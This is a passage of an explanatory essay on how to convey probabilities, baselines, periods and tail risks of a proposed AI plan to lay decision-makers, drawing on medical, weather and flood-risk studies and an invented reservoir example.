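# Communicating the Probabilities and Tail Risks of a Proposed Action to Lay Decision-Makers

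## What a person needs to know before approving an AI's plan

Risk communication means telling people what harm an action or a hazard may cause, and how likely that harm is, so that they can decide what to do. Weather services, intelligence analysts and emergency planners do this, as do doctors when they describe a drug's side effects. AI systems have recently started doing it too. An AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks for someone, commonly asks for permission before a consequential step. The person or body it acts for, called the principal, approves or refuses the plan. Many principals have no training in statistics or in the subject of the plan.

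Approval gives a person control over an AI's plan only if they understand what could happen once they approve it. Permission requests often omit this information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports about agents that work on people's files, and links 31 of them to prompts that showed a command but not its effect. For instance, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

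Asking a person for approval does not by itself stop unwanted actions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. In the group that wrote its own standing rules beforehand, 148 of these unrequested actions went through, and participants had personally approved 133 of them. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and they warn that a run of approvals may reflect fatigue rather than preference. Better information seems to help. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) found that people who were shown an action's consequences understood more than people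 who saw a bare prompt, and approved fewer of the harmful requests (24% against 55%).

An adviser can describe the same risk accurately in two ways and get opposite decisions. In *Communicating the Benefits of Chronic Preventive Therapy*, Hux and Naylor (1995) asked 100 outpatients whether they would take a drug to lower the fats in their blood. They presented the same figures in three ways, as if describing three different drugs. When the description promised a "34% reduction in heart attacks", 88% of the patients said yes. Only 42% said yes when it gave the absolute risk, meaning the actual chance of a heart attack, according to Hembroff, Holmes-Rovner and Wills (2004) in *Treatment decision-making and the form of risk communication*.

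Hembroff and colleagues found the same kind of shift with a harm. In a telephone survey, they asked 952 adults in Michigan to imagine a friend who was very likely to get a crippling bone disease, and a medicine that would greatly reduce her chances of it. Two-thirds would recommend the medicine. When some respondents then heard that it would also "double her risk of breast cancer", the share recommending it fell by more than two-thirds. The share fell by less among others who heard that the risk would rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000. The researchers' explanation is that people who did not know the starting risk assumed one that was far too high. Both descriptions are accurate, but the one with numbers gives more information because it includes the size of the risk as well as the fact that it doubles.

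Even when the figures are complete, their wording can change a person's choice. *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies* (1982) reports an experiment in which 238 patients, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians chose between surgery and radiation for an imagined lung cancer. All three groups found surgery more appealing when the figures gave the probability of living than when they gave the probability of dying, although either number can be calculated from the other. Many psychologists consider such a shift plainly irrational. Gerd Gigerenzer, in *On the Supposed Evidence for Libertarian Paternalism*, disputes that logically equivalent descriptions must always lead a rational person to the same choice. A listener may take a speaker's wording as a hint, but when an AI is describing its own plan, a person who follows the hint hands part of the decision back to the AI.

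### An invented plan for a reservoir

Suppose an AI advises a town council to keep the town's reservoir fuller in winter, and the councillors, who are not engineers, have to vote on the plan. It would save £400,000 a year for 20 years, but it would also raise two risks. The chance that a riverside road floods would rise from 4 in 100 to 6 in 100 each winter. The chance that the dam breaches would rise from 1 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000 a year. About 2,000 people live downstream. If the dam breached, there would be a 9 in 10 chance that 100 of them would die and a 1 in 10 chance that 1,200 would.

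A *probability* is a number for how likely an event is, such as 3 in 100,000. *Severity* is how bad the event would be, in deaths, money or whatever else matters to the people deciding. In ordinary speech "risk" can mean either, and analysts use the word loosely too. *Quantitative Risk Analysis* (Paté-Cornell, 2025) notes that it can refer simply to a system's probability of failure, and that a qualitative assessment may produce only an adjective such as "small". *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) gave engineers a fuller definition, in which a risk is a set of scenarios, each with its likelihood and consequences.

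A set like this that covers every possible outcome is called a *distribution of outcomes*. The dam's distribution has three outcomes: no breach, a breach that kills 100 people, and a breach that kills 1,200. The very harmful, very improbable outcomes form the tail of the distribution, and *tail risk* is the chance that one of them happens. A councillor who hears only that a breach "would probably kill about 100 people" has not been told about the one breach in ten that would kill 1,200.

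The *baseline* is the risk that exists if the council refuses the plan. It is easy to forget because refusing feels safe. Kaplan and Garrick open their paper by observing that people cannot avoid risk, only choose between risks. If the council refuses this plan, the dam will still have a 1 in 100,000 chance of breaching each year, and the road will still flood in 4 winters out of 100.

*Expected loss* condenses the distribution into one figure. The method, as TU Delft's *Definition of Risk* sets it out for a single scenario, is to multiply the probability per year by the damage. With several scenarios one adds up the products:

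expected loss = (probability of outcome 1 × its loss) + (probability of outcome 2 × its loss) + …

With the plan, a million years of operation would bring on average 30 breaches, of which 27 would kill 100 people each and 3 would kill 1,200 each. That makes 6,300 deaths, or 0.0063 a year.

| | Without the plan | With the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Saving | none | £400,000 a year for 20 years |
| Riverside road floods | 4 in 100 each winter | 6 in 100 each winter |
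| Dam breaches | 1 in 100,000 a year | 3 in 100,000 a year |
| Breach that kills 100 | 9 in 1,000,000 a year | 27 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Breach that kills 1,200 | 1 in 1,000,000 a year | 3 in 1,000,000 a year |
| Expected deaths from a breach | 0.0021 a year | 0.0063 a year |

The plan therefore adds 0.0042 expected deaths a year, or about one death every 240 years, and saves the town about £95 million per expected death. The worst breaches make up only a tenth of all breaches but account for 57% of the expected deaths, so an adviser who left them out as too unlikely to mention would understate the expected loss of life by more than half.

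Still, expected loss is an average, so it doesn't show how the possible losses are distributed. A plan that caused one fatal accident about every 240 years, and could never do anything worse, would have the same expected loss as the reservoir plan. But the reservoir plan will almost certainly kill nobody in its 20 years, and has a very small chance of killing more than half the people in the valley. A council might reasonably care about that difference, but can take it into account only if it has seen the distribution as well as the average.

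The person approving a plan also needs to know what its probabilities are based on. Trevena, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2013), in *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, distinguish the randomness of future events from a lack of the knowledge needed to predict them. Whether a storm comes next January is random. Uncertainty about whether the true chance of a breach is 3 in 100,000 or 10 in 100,000 comes from a lack of knowledge, and better surveys of the dam could reduce it. The figures in the invented case are simply given, but a real adviser should tell the council how firm they are.

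### Weighing the risks and agreeing with the adviser

People *weigh correctly* when their choice responds to the probability and severity of each outcome as their own values require. A council that weighs correctly would reconsider the reservoir plan if the chance of a breach turned out to be 3 in 1,000, but would not change its vote just because someone had reworded the figures. Researchers can test for this by changing the numbers and seeing whether decisions change, though the definition does not settle how the council should vote.

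In medicine, some people who understand the odds still decline the treatment with the better survival rate. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1981) interviewed 37 healthy volunteers, all firefighters or business executives, about cancer of the larynx. Radiation gives a lower chance of survival than surgery but preserves normal or nearly normal speech, and their analysis indicated that about 20% of the volunteers would choose radiation to keep their voices. McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) found that patients with operable lung cancer strongly disliked any risk of immediate death. Radiotherapy came out as the better treatment for several of them, even though surgery may offer better survival at five years.

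Two council members can understand the figures perfectly and still vote differently. One may think that 1,200 deaths in a single night are far worse than twelve separate accidents that each kill 100, because the town would not recover, and so vote against the plan. The other may vote for it. The rate at which people accept an AI's advice therefore does not measure how well the AI explained the risks.

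Another reason to distinguish agreement from understanding is that the adviser's own recommendation can depend on wording. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 240 high-stakes decisions, describing each by either the chance of success or the matching chance of failure. The recommendation changed between "yes", "no" and "uncertain" in 32.4% of cases. Reversals between "yes" and "no" were rare, at 0.63%, and most changes were into or out of "uncertain". In a smaller trial, first converting the probabilities to one standard form cut the changes from 34.2% to 6.7%. The models in the study are no longer the newest, so the exact rates may have changed. But a person who simply agreed with these advisers would in many cases have accepted a recommendation that depended on how the question was phrased.

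### Ignoring the catastrophe, or letting it rule

People misjudge rare disasters in two opposite ways. Some treat a very small chance as zero, while others base the whole decision on the disaster, however unlikely it is.

In *Insurance for Low-Probability Hazards* (McClelland, Schulze and Coursey, 1993), laboratory subjects bid real money for insurance against losing $4, at chances of loss from 1% to 90%. Average bids stayed close to the expected loss until the chance fell to 1%. At that chance, the expected loss was four cents, but some people bid nothing and others bid much more than four cents. This split persisted when the researchers raised the loss to $40 and let people gain experience over 50 rounds. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* (Schade, Kunreuther and Koellinger, 2012) used large sums and much smaller chances, and again many people would pay nothing while many others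 would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the researchers gave only a vague probability, raising it a thousandfold had almost no effect on what people offered, a pattern psychologists call probability neglect.

It is less clear which failure is more common outside the laboratory. *Broad Bracketing for Low Probability Events* (Chaudhry, Hand and Kunreuther, 2020) starts from the view that people tend to underprepare for rare catastrophes. *Neglecting Disaster* (Kunreuther and Pauly, 2004) suggests this is because finding out the true probability of a rare event takes effort, and many people never begin, even when insurers offer cover at a favourable price. If that is right, an adviser who supplies the probability removes part of the obstacle. But *Regulating Consumer Demand in Insurance Markets* (2010), a review of research on what people buy, reports that most consumers are either hardly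 interested in catastrophe insurance or oddly keen on it.

In the reservoir case, a councillor who ignores the tail risk considers only the £400,000 a year and a slightly wetter road, and would vote the same way if a breach were a hundred times likelier. A councillor who focuses only on the tail risk sees 1,200 deaths and would vote no even if the chance were a thousand times smaller. That councillor may also overlook that the same disaster could happen without the plan. If both sit on the same council, a warning vivid enough to make the first consider a breach could overwhelm the second, and a comparison that reassures the second could make the first more likely to ignore the risk. The council's average response might look sensible even if no member responds that way.

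### Where the evidence comes from

Most of what researchers know about describing probabilities to lay people comes from medicine. Zikmund-Fisher and Ancker (2025), in *How to Make Sense of the Making Numbers Meaningful Systematic Review*, say that the largest review, the Making Numbers Meaningful project, covered patients and lay people reading health figures and excluded professional audiences and other subjects. They conclude that no format is best for all purposes. Schapira (2025), in *Reflecting on the Universal Meaning of Numbers in Health and Risk Communication*, reports that the review included 316 studies and asks how far they generalise even within medicine. Many participants were students, members of jury pools or online volunteers who did not face the decision they read about, and someone in treatment for cancer may interpret a number differently.

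Applying the medical research to an AI's plan is a bigger step. A patient usually decides about a risk to their own body, whereas a council decides for 2,000 other people. The harms in medical studies also mostly affect one person at a time. The probabilities differ too. A drug's side effects have a rate counted in a population, but nobody has counted how often this dam breaches at this water level, so the 3 in 100,000 would have to be a judgement about a single event. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, written for the agency's own experts, found a lack of research on how to communicate such probabilities. Intelligence analysis, climate reporting and emergency planning are closer to this case, because their experts have to put judged probabilities into words for people who must act on them.

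Most research on AI systems has so far addressed other questions. The approval studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues covered emails, files and purchases, where an error is unwelcome but not catastrophic. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) tested whether nine language models, most of them small, choose verbal descriptions that match the numbers they are given. The models were consistent, but their descriptions often did not match the numbers, especially descriptions of how uncertain an estimate was. This is a reason to check an AI's wording, but the study does not show what a lay reader would decide based on that wording.

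Some medical findings should apply more readily than others to decisions outside medicine. When an experiment shows that people misread a format or cannot compare two numbers, the problem comes from the reader and the notation, so there is little reason to expect a councillor deciding on a dam to do better than a patient. Both physicians and patients found a treatment more attractive when its outcomes were given as survival figures rather than mortality figures, which suggests that expertise in the subject offers little protection. Findings about which format makes people want a treatment are a weaker guide, because they depend on what people already believe about the illness and the drug, and on how much they trust the doctor.

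## Stating the event, the period and the change the plan makes

A correctly calculated probability can still leave the reader unsure what it refers to. "A 6 in 100 chance of flooding" could mean flooding in one winter or at some point in 20 years. It could include any water on the road, or only floods deep enough to close it. The road already floods in 4 winters out of 100, and a councillor who hears only the first figure cannot tell how much of the risk comes from the plan. An adviser needs to settle these points before choosing whether to present the risk in words, numbers or pictures.

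### The event and its reference class

The *reference class* of a probability is the set of cases it describes. When an engineer says that a road floods in 6 winters out of 100, the class is winters. "A 30% chance of rain tomorrow" has no stated class, so people supply one themselves.

In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin, Milan and New York what that forecast means. They offered three readings: rain in 30% of the region, rain for 30% of the time, or rain on 30% of days like tomorrow. Meteorologists mean the third. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose it, but only a fifth to a third of the people in the European cities did. The most common choice there was 30% of the time, and many Europeans picked the correct reading as the worst of the three. One person in Milan said, "A percentage of days is most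 absurd." Others, answering in their own words, thought 3 out of 10 meteorologists expected rain.

Most of these people understood the number and could restate it as 3 in 10, but they misunderstood what it was a fraction of. The mistake makes a possible event seem certain, because someone who expects rain for 30% of the time is sure that it will rain. Susan Joslyn, a psychologist at the University of Washington, described the same confusion with area and time in *People's misperceptions cloud their understanding of rainy weather forecasts* (2009).

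Long exposure to such forecasts seems to help only slightly. Dutch forecasts had included rain probabilities since 1975, yet most people in Amsterdam misread them. People who had lived with probability forecasts for a larger share of their lives did better, but the correlation was only 0.2. An AI that uses the same unexplained format every day should not expect its user to learn what it means just by seeing it often.

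How often people misread the forecast depends partly on how researchers word the question. Gigerenzer and colleagues discuss a 1980 survey of 79 people in Oregon, mostly students, in which the answer choices were longer and more carefully worded. Only 3% chose the "time" reading and 3% the "area" reading, though more than half confused rain at a particular point with rain somewhere in the area. People who misread the forecast don't always act differently, either. On average, those who chose "days" would take an umbrella once the chance of rain reached 56%, and those who chose "time" would take one at 54%.

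The consequences can be greater with a drug. A psychiatrist used to tell patients that Prozac carried a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem, and many thought this meant problems in 30–50% of their own sexual encounters. He then began saying that three to five of every ten people he treated had such problems, and his patients seemed less anxious. This is one doctor's experience, but it fits the survey, because the patients who misread the figure also thought the harm was certain to happen.

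The reservoir figures can be misread in a similar way. "3 in 100,000" is the yearly chance of a single breach that would kill at least 100 of the valley's 2,000 residents. A councillor who is used to health statistics might think it means that 3 in every 100,000 residents would die, which would round to no deaths in the valley. With the plan, the risk to any one resident is about 3 in 1,000,000 a year, which is the 0.0063 expected deaths divided by 2,000 people. A resident deciding whether to move might want that number, but the council needs the chance of a breach. An adviser who quoted the resident's risk without saying so would make the disaster look ten times rarer than it is.

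For a medical risk, Trevena and colleagues recommend a sentence such as "Every year 10 in 100 people with pre-diabetes develop diabetes", which states both the class and the period. The dam has no such population to count, but the class can consist of predictions instead. Gigerenzer and colleagues propose telling the public that it rains in 3 out of 10 cases when meteorologists make this prediction. An AI could likewise say, "If I made this estimate for 100,000 dams, I would expect about 3 of them to breach within a year." The council would then know that the figure is a judgement. It is very hard to check, because an adviser would need hundreds of thousands of dam estimates to see even a handful of breaches, whereas a rain forecaster can test a 30% forecast against a few months of weather.

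The event also needs a threshold. In a rain forecast, the threshold is any measurable rain, so the percentage doesn't indicate how much will fall. "The riverside road floods" likewise needs a stated water depth and length of closure.

### The period

In the 1970s few American motorists wore seat belts, although most knew that belts work. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Accident Probabilities and Seat Belt Usage*, thought that drivers were judging one trip at a time. They estimated that about 1 trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and 1 in 100,000 in a disabling injury, so a driver could reasonably feel that wearing a belt on any single trip was not worth the trouble. But the average American made about 800 car trips a year, or 40,000 in 50 years of driving. Over that many trips, the chance of a fatal accident was about 1 in 100, and the chance of at least one disabling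 injury was about 1 in 3.

To get from one trip to a lifetime, start with the chance of escaping harm. If the probability of harm on each occasion is *p*, the chance of escaping once is 1 − *p*. If the occasions are independent, the chance of escaping *n* times in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. In all other cases the harm happens at least once:

chance of at least one harm = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

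When *n* × *p* is much smaller than 1, the chance of at least one event in *n* years is very close to *n* × *p*. The dam's yearly 3 in 100,000 therefore becomes 60 in 100,000, or 6 in 10,000, over the 20 years of the plan. This shortcut fails for the road, where 20 × 6% would give an impossible 120%. The full formula gives 1 − 0.94^20, or 71%.

| | Without the plan | With the plan | Difference | Multiple |
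|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road floods, one winter | 4 in 100 | 6 in 100 | 2 in 100 | 1.5 |
| Road floods at least once in 20 winters | 56 in 100 | 71 in 100 | 15 in 100 | 1.3 |
| Dam breaches, one year | 1 in 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 3 |
| Dam breaches at least once in 20 years | 2 in 10,000 | 6 in 10,000 | 4 in 10,000 | 3 |

Slovic and colleagues also tested the longer period on 79 people, mostly students. One group read the risks of a single trip, and the other read those of a lifetime of 40,000 trips. In the lifetime group, 39% expected to wear seat belts more, whereas about 10% of the single-trip group expected any change. Support for a law requiring belts or air bags was 78% in the lifetime group and 54% in the single-trip group. However, the researchers had also told the lifetime group that wearing a belt was "quite important" and the single-trip group that it was "just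 not necessary", so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the period from that of the advice. It also measured intentions, which the researchers doubted would last through years of safe driving.

That doubt came from their account of how drivers learn. Every safe trip rewards drivers who skipped the belt, while those who wore it see no benefit. Someone who approves an AI agent's actions one at a time may learn in much the same way. If each action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing serious harm, nearly every approval turns out well, and careful checking seems to achieve nothing. Yet an agent that takes 5,000 such independent actions has about a 39% chance of causing serious harm at least once. A person deciding whether to let the agent run for a month needs that figure much more than the 1 in 10,000.

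The formula can mislead badly when the risks are not independent. Suppose that nine agents in ten never cause harm, and the tenth has a fault that causes harm in 1 action out of 1,000. The average is still 1 in 10,000 per action. But an agent picked at random has only about a 10% chance of ever causing harm in 5,000 actions, and a faulty one would cause it about five times. An adviser who applied the formula to the average would overstate the chance of any harm and understate the chance of repeated harm. The same problem arises with a dam if the engineers do not know whether its foundations are sound, because foundations that are weak this year will be weak next year too.

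Engineers often state a yearly probability as a *return period*, the average time between events. A "100-year flood" is a flood with a 1 in 100 chance of being equalled or exceeded in any one year. Holmes and Dinicola (2010) acknowledge in *100-Year flood* that the term often confuses people unfamiliar with flood statistics. Polatel (2026), a flood engineer in Florida, has repeatedly heard people say after a "1-in-500-year" storm that they are safe for another 499 years. If the yearly chance stays at 1%, a house has about a 26% chance of at least one "100-year" flood during a 30-year mortgage. Over a century the chance is 63%, so more than a third of centuries would have no such flood, and some would have several.

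Grounds, LeClerc and Joslyn tested this misreading in *Expressing Flood Likelihood* (2017). According to the American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages*, they showed 243 students the flood levels of an imaginary creek. Some students saw return periods, some yearly percentages, and some only the letters A, B and C. The researchers told part of each group that a flood had happened last year, and the rest that the last one was ten years ago. Students who saw return periods thought a flood was more likely if there had been none for ten years, as though one were due. Those who saw only letters thought it was more likely if one had happened last year. Both errors were smallest among students who saw percentages, and a second experiment with 803 people gave the same pattern. People who saw percentages still overestimated the risk, but by less than the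 others, and they were not much less concerned.

In *What Are Flood Maps?*, the US Federal Emergency Management Agency also considers "1-percent annual chance" the more accurate term. An AI should be at least as careful when describing the risk from a dam. "A once-in-33,000-years event" is arithmetically the same as 3 in 100,000 a year, but a councillor could easily think it means the event is 33,000 years away.

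A return period can also change, even though it looks permanent. In Polatel's example, a river gauge with 40 years of records measures a "500-year" flood. After adding that flood to the data, engineers may find that it was closer to a 200-year or 300-year event. Changes in climate, land use and drainage can also shift the probability. Floods tend to come in clusters too, which casts doubt on the assumption that years are independent.

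The sensible period is usually the one the decision covers. The council is voting on 20 years of operation, so it should see the 20-year risk, with the yearly figure beside it for comparison with other yearly figures. A much longer period can hide the plan's effect. Over 100 winters, the probability of at least one flood on the road would be 98% if the council refused the plan and 99.8% if it approved, which looks like almost no difference. If the harm is likely to recur, it helps to add the average number of events, which over 20 winters would be 0.8 floods without the plan and 1.2 with it.

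This advice is based mainly on arithmetic because few experiments have tested the choice of period. *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2* (Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues, 2025), part of the Making Numbers Meaningful review, found only one study of how the period affects people's perceptions and intentions, and judged the evidence insufficient.

### The change from the baseline

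News stories often report only a relative risk, such as "mushrooms cut the risk by half". Farmer, Freeman and colleagues (2026) tested what readers understand from such a sentence in *The benefits of providing absolute rather than relative risks*. In March 2019 they arranged for the BBC News website to run two versions of a real story about mushrooms and mild cognitive impairment, a slight decline in mental ability. According to one version, eating more than two portions a week lowered the chance of the condition by 50%. The other gave the absolute risks: about 9 in 100 among people who ate that much, against 19 in 100 among those who ate less than one portion. After exclusions, 1,093 readers had answered questions about what they had read.

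Readers who had seen only "50%" had to estimate the two absolute risks. Their median error was 11 percentage points for the higher risk and 6 for the lower. Readers who had seen the absolute risks only had to remember them, and their median error was zero for both. The mean error for the higher risk was 16.1 points in the first group and 5.6 in the second, and for the lower risk it was 9.4 and 3.5.

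One group only had to recall numbers, while the other had to estimate numbers that nobody could have worked out from the story. The gap therefore measures how much accuracy readers lose when a writer leaves out the baseline, and is weak evidence about which format is easier to understand. The readers were also unusual in that about 80% had a university degree and all had chosen to follow a link at the end of the article. Less educated readers might make larger errors, though education did not predict accuracy within this sample.

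The median guesses were nevertheless close to the truth, at 17 and 9 in 100 compared with the true 19 and 9, because high and low guesses cancelled out. But 97% of readers were wrong, and some gave figures that implied mushrooms raised the risk. A council is too small to rely on errors cancelling out. People also have some idea how common mental decline is, but few have any idea how often dams breach. Farmer and colleagues doubt that the median would be as accurate for a risk of 1 in 10,000.

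Readers found the two versions equally interesting and, on the whole, equally easy to understand. Those who read the relative version rated it less clear only if the researchers had first asked them for the absolute risks. Apparently they had not noticed that these were missing until someone asked. An AI should therefore give the baseline without waiting for the principal to request it.

An adviser should do the subtraction for the reader and state the result, for example "4 in 100 without the plan, 6 in 100 with it, so 2 more in 100." Readers given only the baseline and a percentage change often get the absolute change wrong. Farmer and colleagues cite an earlier study in which only 28% of patients who knew the baseline and the relative change could identify the absolute benefit. Professionals make the same mistake. In *Randomized trial of dentists' understanding*, 4 in 100 patients would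 lose several teeth without treatment, and the treatment reduced that risk by 25%, or by 50% with antibiotics. Many dentists concluded that it would prevent this in 25 or 50 of every 100 patients, when the right answers were 1 and 2. Slightly more dentists were right when they saw absolute numbers, but most still got it wrong.

### Relative figures make an effect look larger

According to Benda and colleagues, there is strong evidence that relative figures make a treatment seem more effective and make people more willing to take it. Of 17 findings on willingness, 14 showed that relative figures increased it and 3 showed no clear effect. Doctors respond in the same way. In *Presenting the improved possibility for staying well might be better*, 68% of general practitioners said yes to a drug described as cutting the risk of cardiovascular death by 50%, but only 18% said yes when the same drug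 was described as raising the chance of avoiding such a death from 98% to 99%. The second description also referred to avoiding death instead of dying, so the relative format may not explain the whole gap.

These results show which format makes an effect look bigger, but not which gives a more accurate impression. Relative figures may help with some tasks. In *How Difference Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1*, Benda, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2025) found weak evidence that people pick the most effective of several treatments more easily from relative figures, and that they calculate an absolute difference more easily from a pair of absolute figures. A council might want relative reductions to rank three dam repairs, but it needs the absolute reductions to decide whether any repair is worth the money.

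The wording of absolute figures can also affect how people see a risk. There is moderate evidence that people worry less about "3 more in 100, on top of 10 in 100" than about "13 in 100 instead of 10 in 100". An adviser can avoid choosing between these wordings by giving both levels and the difference.

Medical researchers also express a difference as the *number needed to treat*, which is how many people must receive a treatment for one of them to benefit. It equals 1 divided by the absolute difference. If a drug lowers the risk of death from 2% to 1%, the relative reduction is 50% and the number needed to treat is 100, as *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk* explains. Trevena and colleagues report that patients understand this number poorly and may therefore overestimate the treatment's effect. Benda and colleagues, who also reviewed later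 evidence, found that it makes people less willing to accept a treatment than more familiar formats do. Both findings make it a poor choice for a lay principal. For the dam, it would be one extra breach for every 50,000 years of operation, which a councillor might well misread as a prediction of when a breach will happen.

The most misleading practice is to use different formats for benefits and harms, which critics of medical reporting call *mismatched framing*. For example, a hypothetical drug might lower the chance of a heart attack from 2 in 100 to 1 in 100 and raise the chance of a stroke from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. For every 100 patients, it would prevent one heart attack and cause one stroke. A leaflet could truthfully state that the drug "halves the risk of a heart attack" and causes a stroke in "only 1 more patient in 100". An opponent could just as truthfully say that it "doubles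 the risk of a stroke" and prevents a heart attack in only 1 patient in 100.

Writers usually use the relative format for benefits. *A Taxonomy of Non-honesty in Public Health Communication* gives the example of breast screening, where "25%" fewer deaths from the disease is the same result as 1 fewer death among 1,000 women. A reader who sees that 25% next to an absolute rate of harm will probably think the trade-off is better than it is.

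An adviser can create the same imbalance by using different periods for benefits and harms. The reservoir plan saves £8 million over 20 years and has a 3 in 100,000 chance of a breach each year. Both figures are correct, but the first covers a period 20 times as long as the second. An AI could easily make this mistake if it took the savings from a budget and the risks from an engineering report. An adviser can avoid it by describing every benefit and harm over the same period, giving the levels with and without the plan and the difference between them.

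### When the harm is catastrophic and very unlikely

For the road, the absolute figures are enough. Councillors know what a flooded road is like and can compare 4 in 100 with 6 in 100. The dam's risk is harder to convey, because each format used alone encourages one of the two errors people make about rare disasters.

"The plan triples the risk of a dam breach" is true whether the risk rises from 1 in 10 to 3 in 10 or from 1 in a billion to 3 in a billion. A councillor who hears only this has to guess the baseline, and the guess is likely to be too high if Hembroff and colleagues interpreted their breast cancer question correctly. Adding that the increase is 2 in 100,000 a year removes the need to guess, but many people will treat a number that small as zero. Some of McClelland and colleagues' subjects ignored a chance of 1 in 100, which is 500 times larger. Over the 20-year period, the increase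 is 4 in 10,000, which is still easy to dismiss.

The multiple shows how much of the remaining danger the plan is responsible for, which the difference does not. If the dam breached after the council approved the plan, the odds would be two to one that the plan had caused it. The multiple may also be the more reliable number, since relative effects tend to be more consistent than absolute ones, according to *A methodological survey of the analysis, reporting and interpretation of Absolute Risk*. That finding comes from medicine, but an engineer may similarly be fairly sure that a higher water level triples the danger and much less sure of the baseline. If the true baseline were 1 in 10,000 a year, the same tripling would add 2 in 10,000. An adviser who is unsure of the baseline should work out the absolute figures for more than one plausible value.

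Another reason to mention the multiple is that small risks add up across many decisions. Suppose an AI gives the same advice to 1,000 towns with similar, independent dams, and each town's risk of a breach over 20 years rises by 4 in 10,000. The chance that at least one dam breaches in that time rises from about 18% to about 45%. A council couldn't learn this from its own figures, but a regulator or the AI's developer would want to know it.

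Farmer and colleagues also accept relative figures when a severe but unlikely harm is easy to prevent, for example by wearing a seat belt. If the council could avoid most of the added danger by lowering the reservoir before big storms, "three times as likely" might be a fair way to get it to consider doing so.

The main objection to giving both figures is that the relative one may influence councillors more than the absolute ones. Benda and colleagues found that a relative figure makes people more willing to act even when it appears alongside other statistics, so adding "three times as likely" to the absolute risks would probably make the council more wary. That would help only the councillors inclined to ignore the breach. But if the adviser leaves the multiple out, an opponent will soon work out that the plan triples the risk, and councillors who first hear this from a campaign leaflet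 may conclude that the adviser was hiding it.

On balance, an adviser should give both the absolute levels and the multiple when the harm is catastrophic or irreversible, when many others will make the same decision, or when the baseline is uncertain. The two absolute levels should come first, so that the reader knows the scale before seeing the multiple. Hembroff and colleagues used a rise from 1 to 2 in 10,000, which is fairly close to the dam's figures, but their baseline was still ten times the dam's, and their respondents were advising an imaginary friend. The case for giving both at this scale therefore depends more on reasoning than on experiment.

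For the reservoir, the statement might read: "The plan would save £8 million over the next 20 years. The chance that the dam breaches at least once in that time would be about 6 in 10,000 with the plan and about 2 in 10,000 without it. The plan would therefore add about 4 in 10,000 to the chance of a breach, tripling it. A breach would probably kill about 100 people, and there is a 1 in 10 chance that it would kill 1,200."

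## Words or numbers for probability

An adviser might tell the council that a breach of the dam "would probably kill about 100 people". In the invented plan, "probably" means a 9 in 10 chance, but few councillors would guess that. Andreadis, Chan and colleagues (2021), in *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, reviewed 33 studies of how lay people understand such words. On average, people took "probable" or "probably" to mean about 70%, and individual answers ranged from 20% to 100%. A councillor who hears 70% leaves a 3 in 10 chance of some other outcome, but the real chance that a breach would kill 1,200 is 1 in 10.

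"Probably", "unlikely" and "rare" are *verbal probability terms*, words or phrases that describe a chance without a number. Doctors and intelligence analysts often prefer them to numbers, and AI systems usually express uncertainty this way too.

### What people take the words to mean

In the review, people took "rare" to mean a 10% chance on average, but their answers ranged from zero to 80%. "Unlikely" averaged 18%, with answers from zero to 85%, and "common" averaged 59%, with answers from 10% to 100%. One person can therefore take "rare" to mean a higher chance than another person takes "common" to mean.

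"Possible" averaged 43%, but that figure may describe hardly anyone's view. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic, 2026) notes earlier research which found that people split into two groups, one putting "possible" near zero and the other near 50%. Apparently some people take the word to mean "it could happen" and others "it may well happen". An adviser who calls a dam breach "possible", meaning only that it could happen, will leave some council members thinking that it may well happen.

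Lay readers can misunderstand everyday words that experts have given a technical meaning, as drug leaflets show. Under European Commission guidelines, a "common" side effect affects 1–10% of patients and a "rare" one affects 0.01–0.1%. *Regulatory Interventions for Package Inserts and Patient Medication Information* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 120 patients taking statins, drugs that lower cholesterol. Those who read "common" estimated the chance at 34.2% on average, compared with 8.1% among those who read the equivalent number. For "rare", the averages were 18.0% and 2.1%. Even 2.1% is about 20 times the top of the official range, so patients given the number also overestimated the rare side effect, but by much less. In a survey of 1,003 adults in England, 81% thought that a "common" mild side effect would affect more than 1 person in 10, and 84% thought so of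 a "very common" one, so adding "very" made little difference to their answers.

These percentages depend partly on how researchers ask the question. Someone answering on a scale from 0 to 100 is unlikely to write 0.01. Andreadis and colleagues mention a study of 262 women at breast cancer check-ups who could choose only from chances between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, and 58% of them chose 1 in 10,000 for "rare". The safer conclusion is that the word has no fixed number attached, so people take one from whatever else they are shown. It would be wrong to conclude that patients really expect one in ten of them to suffer every "rare" side effect.

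### Official scales and bracketed numbers

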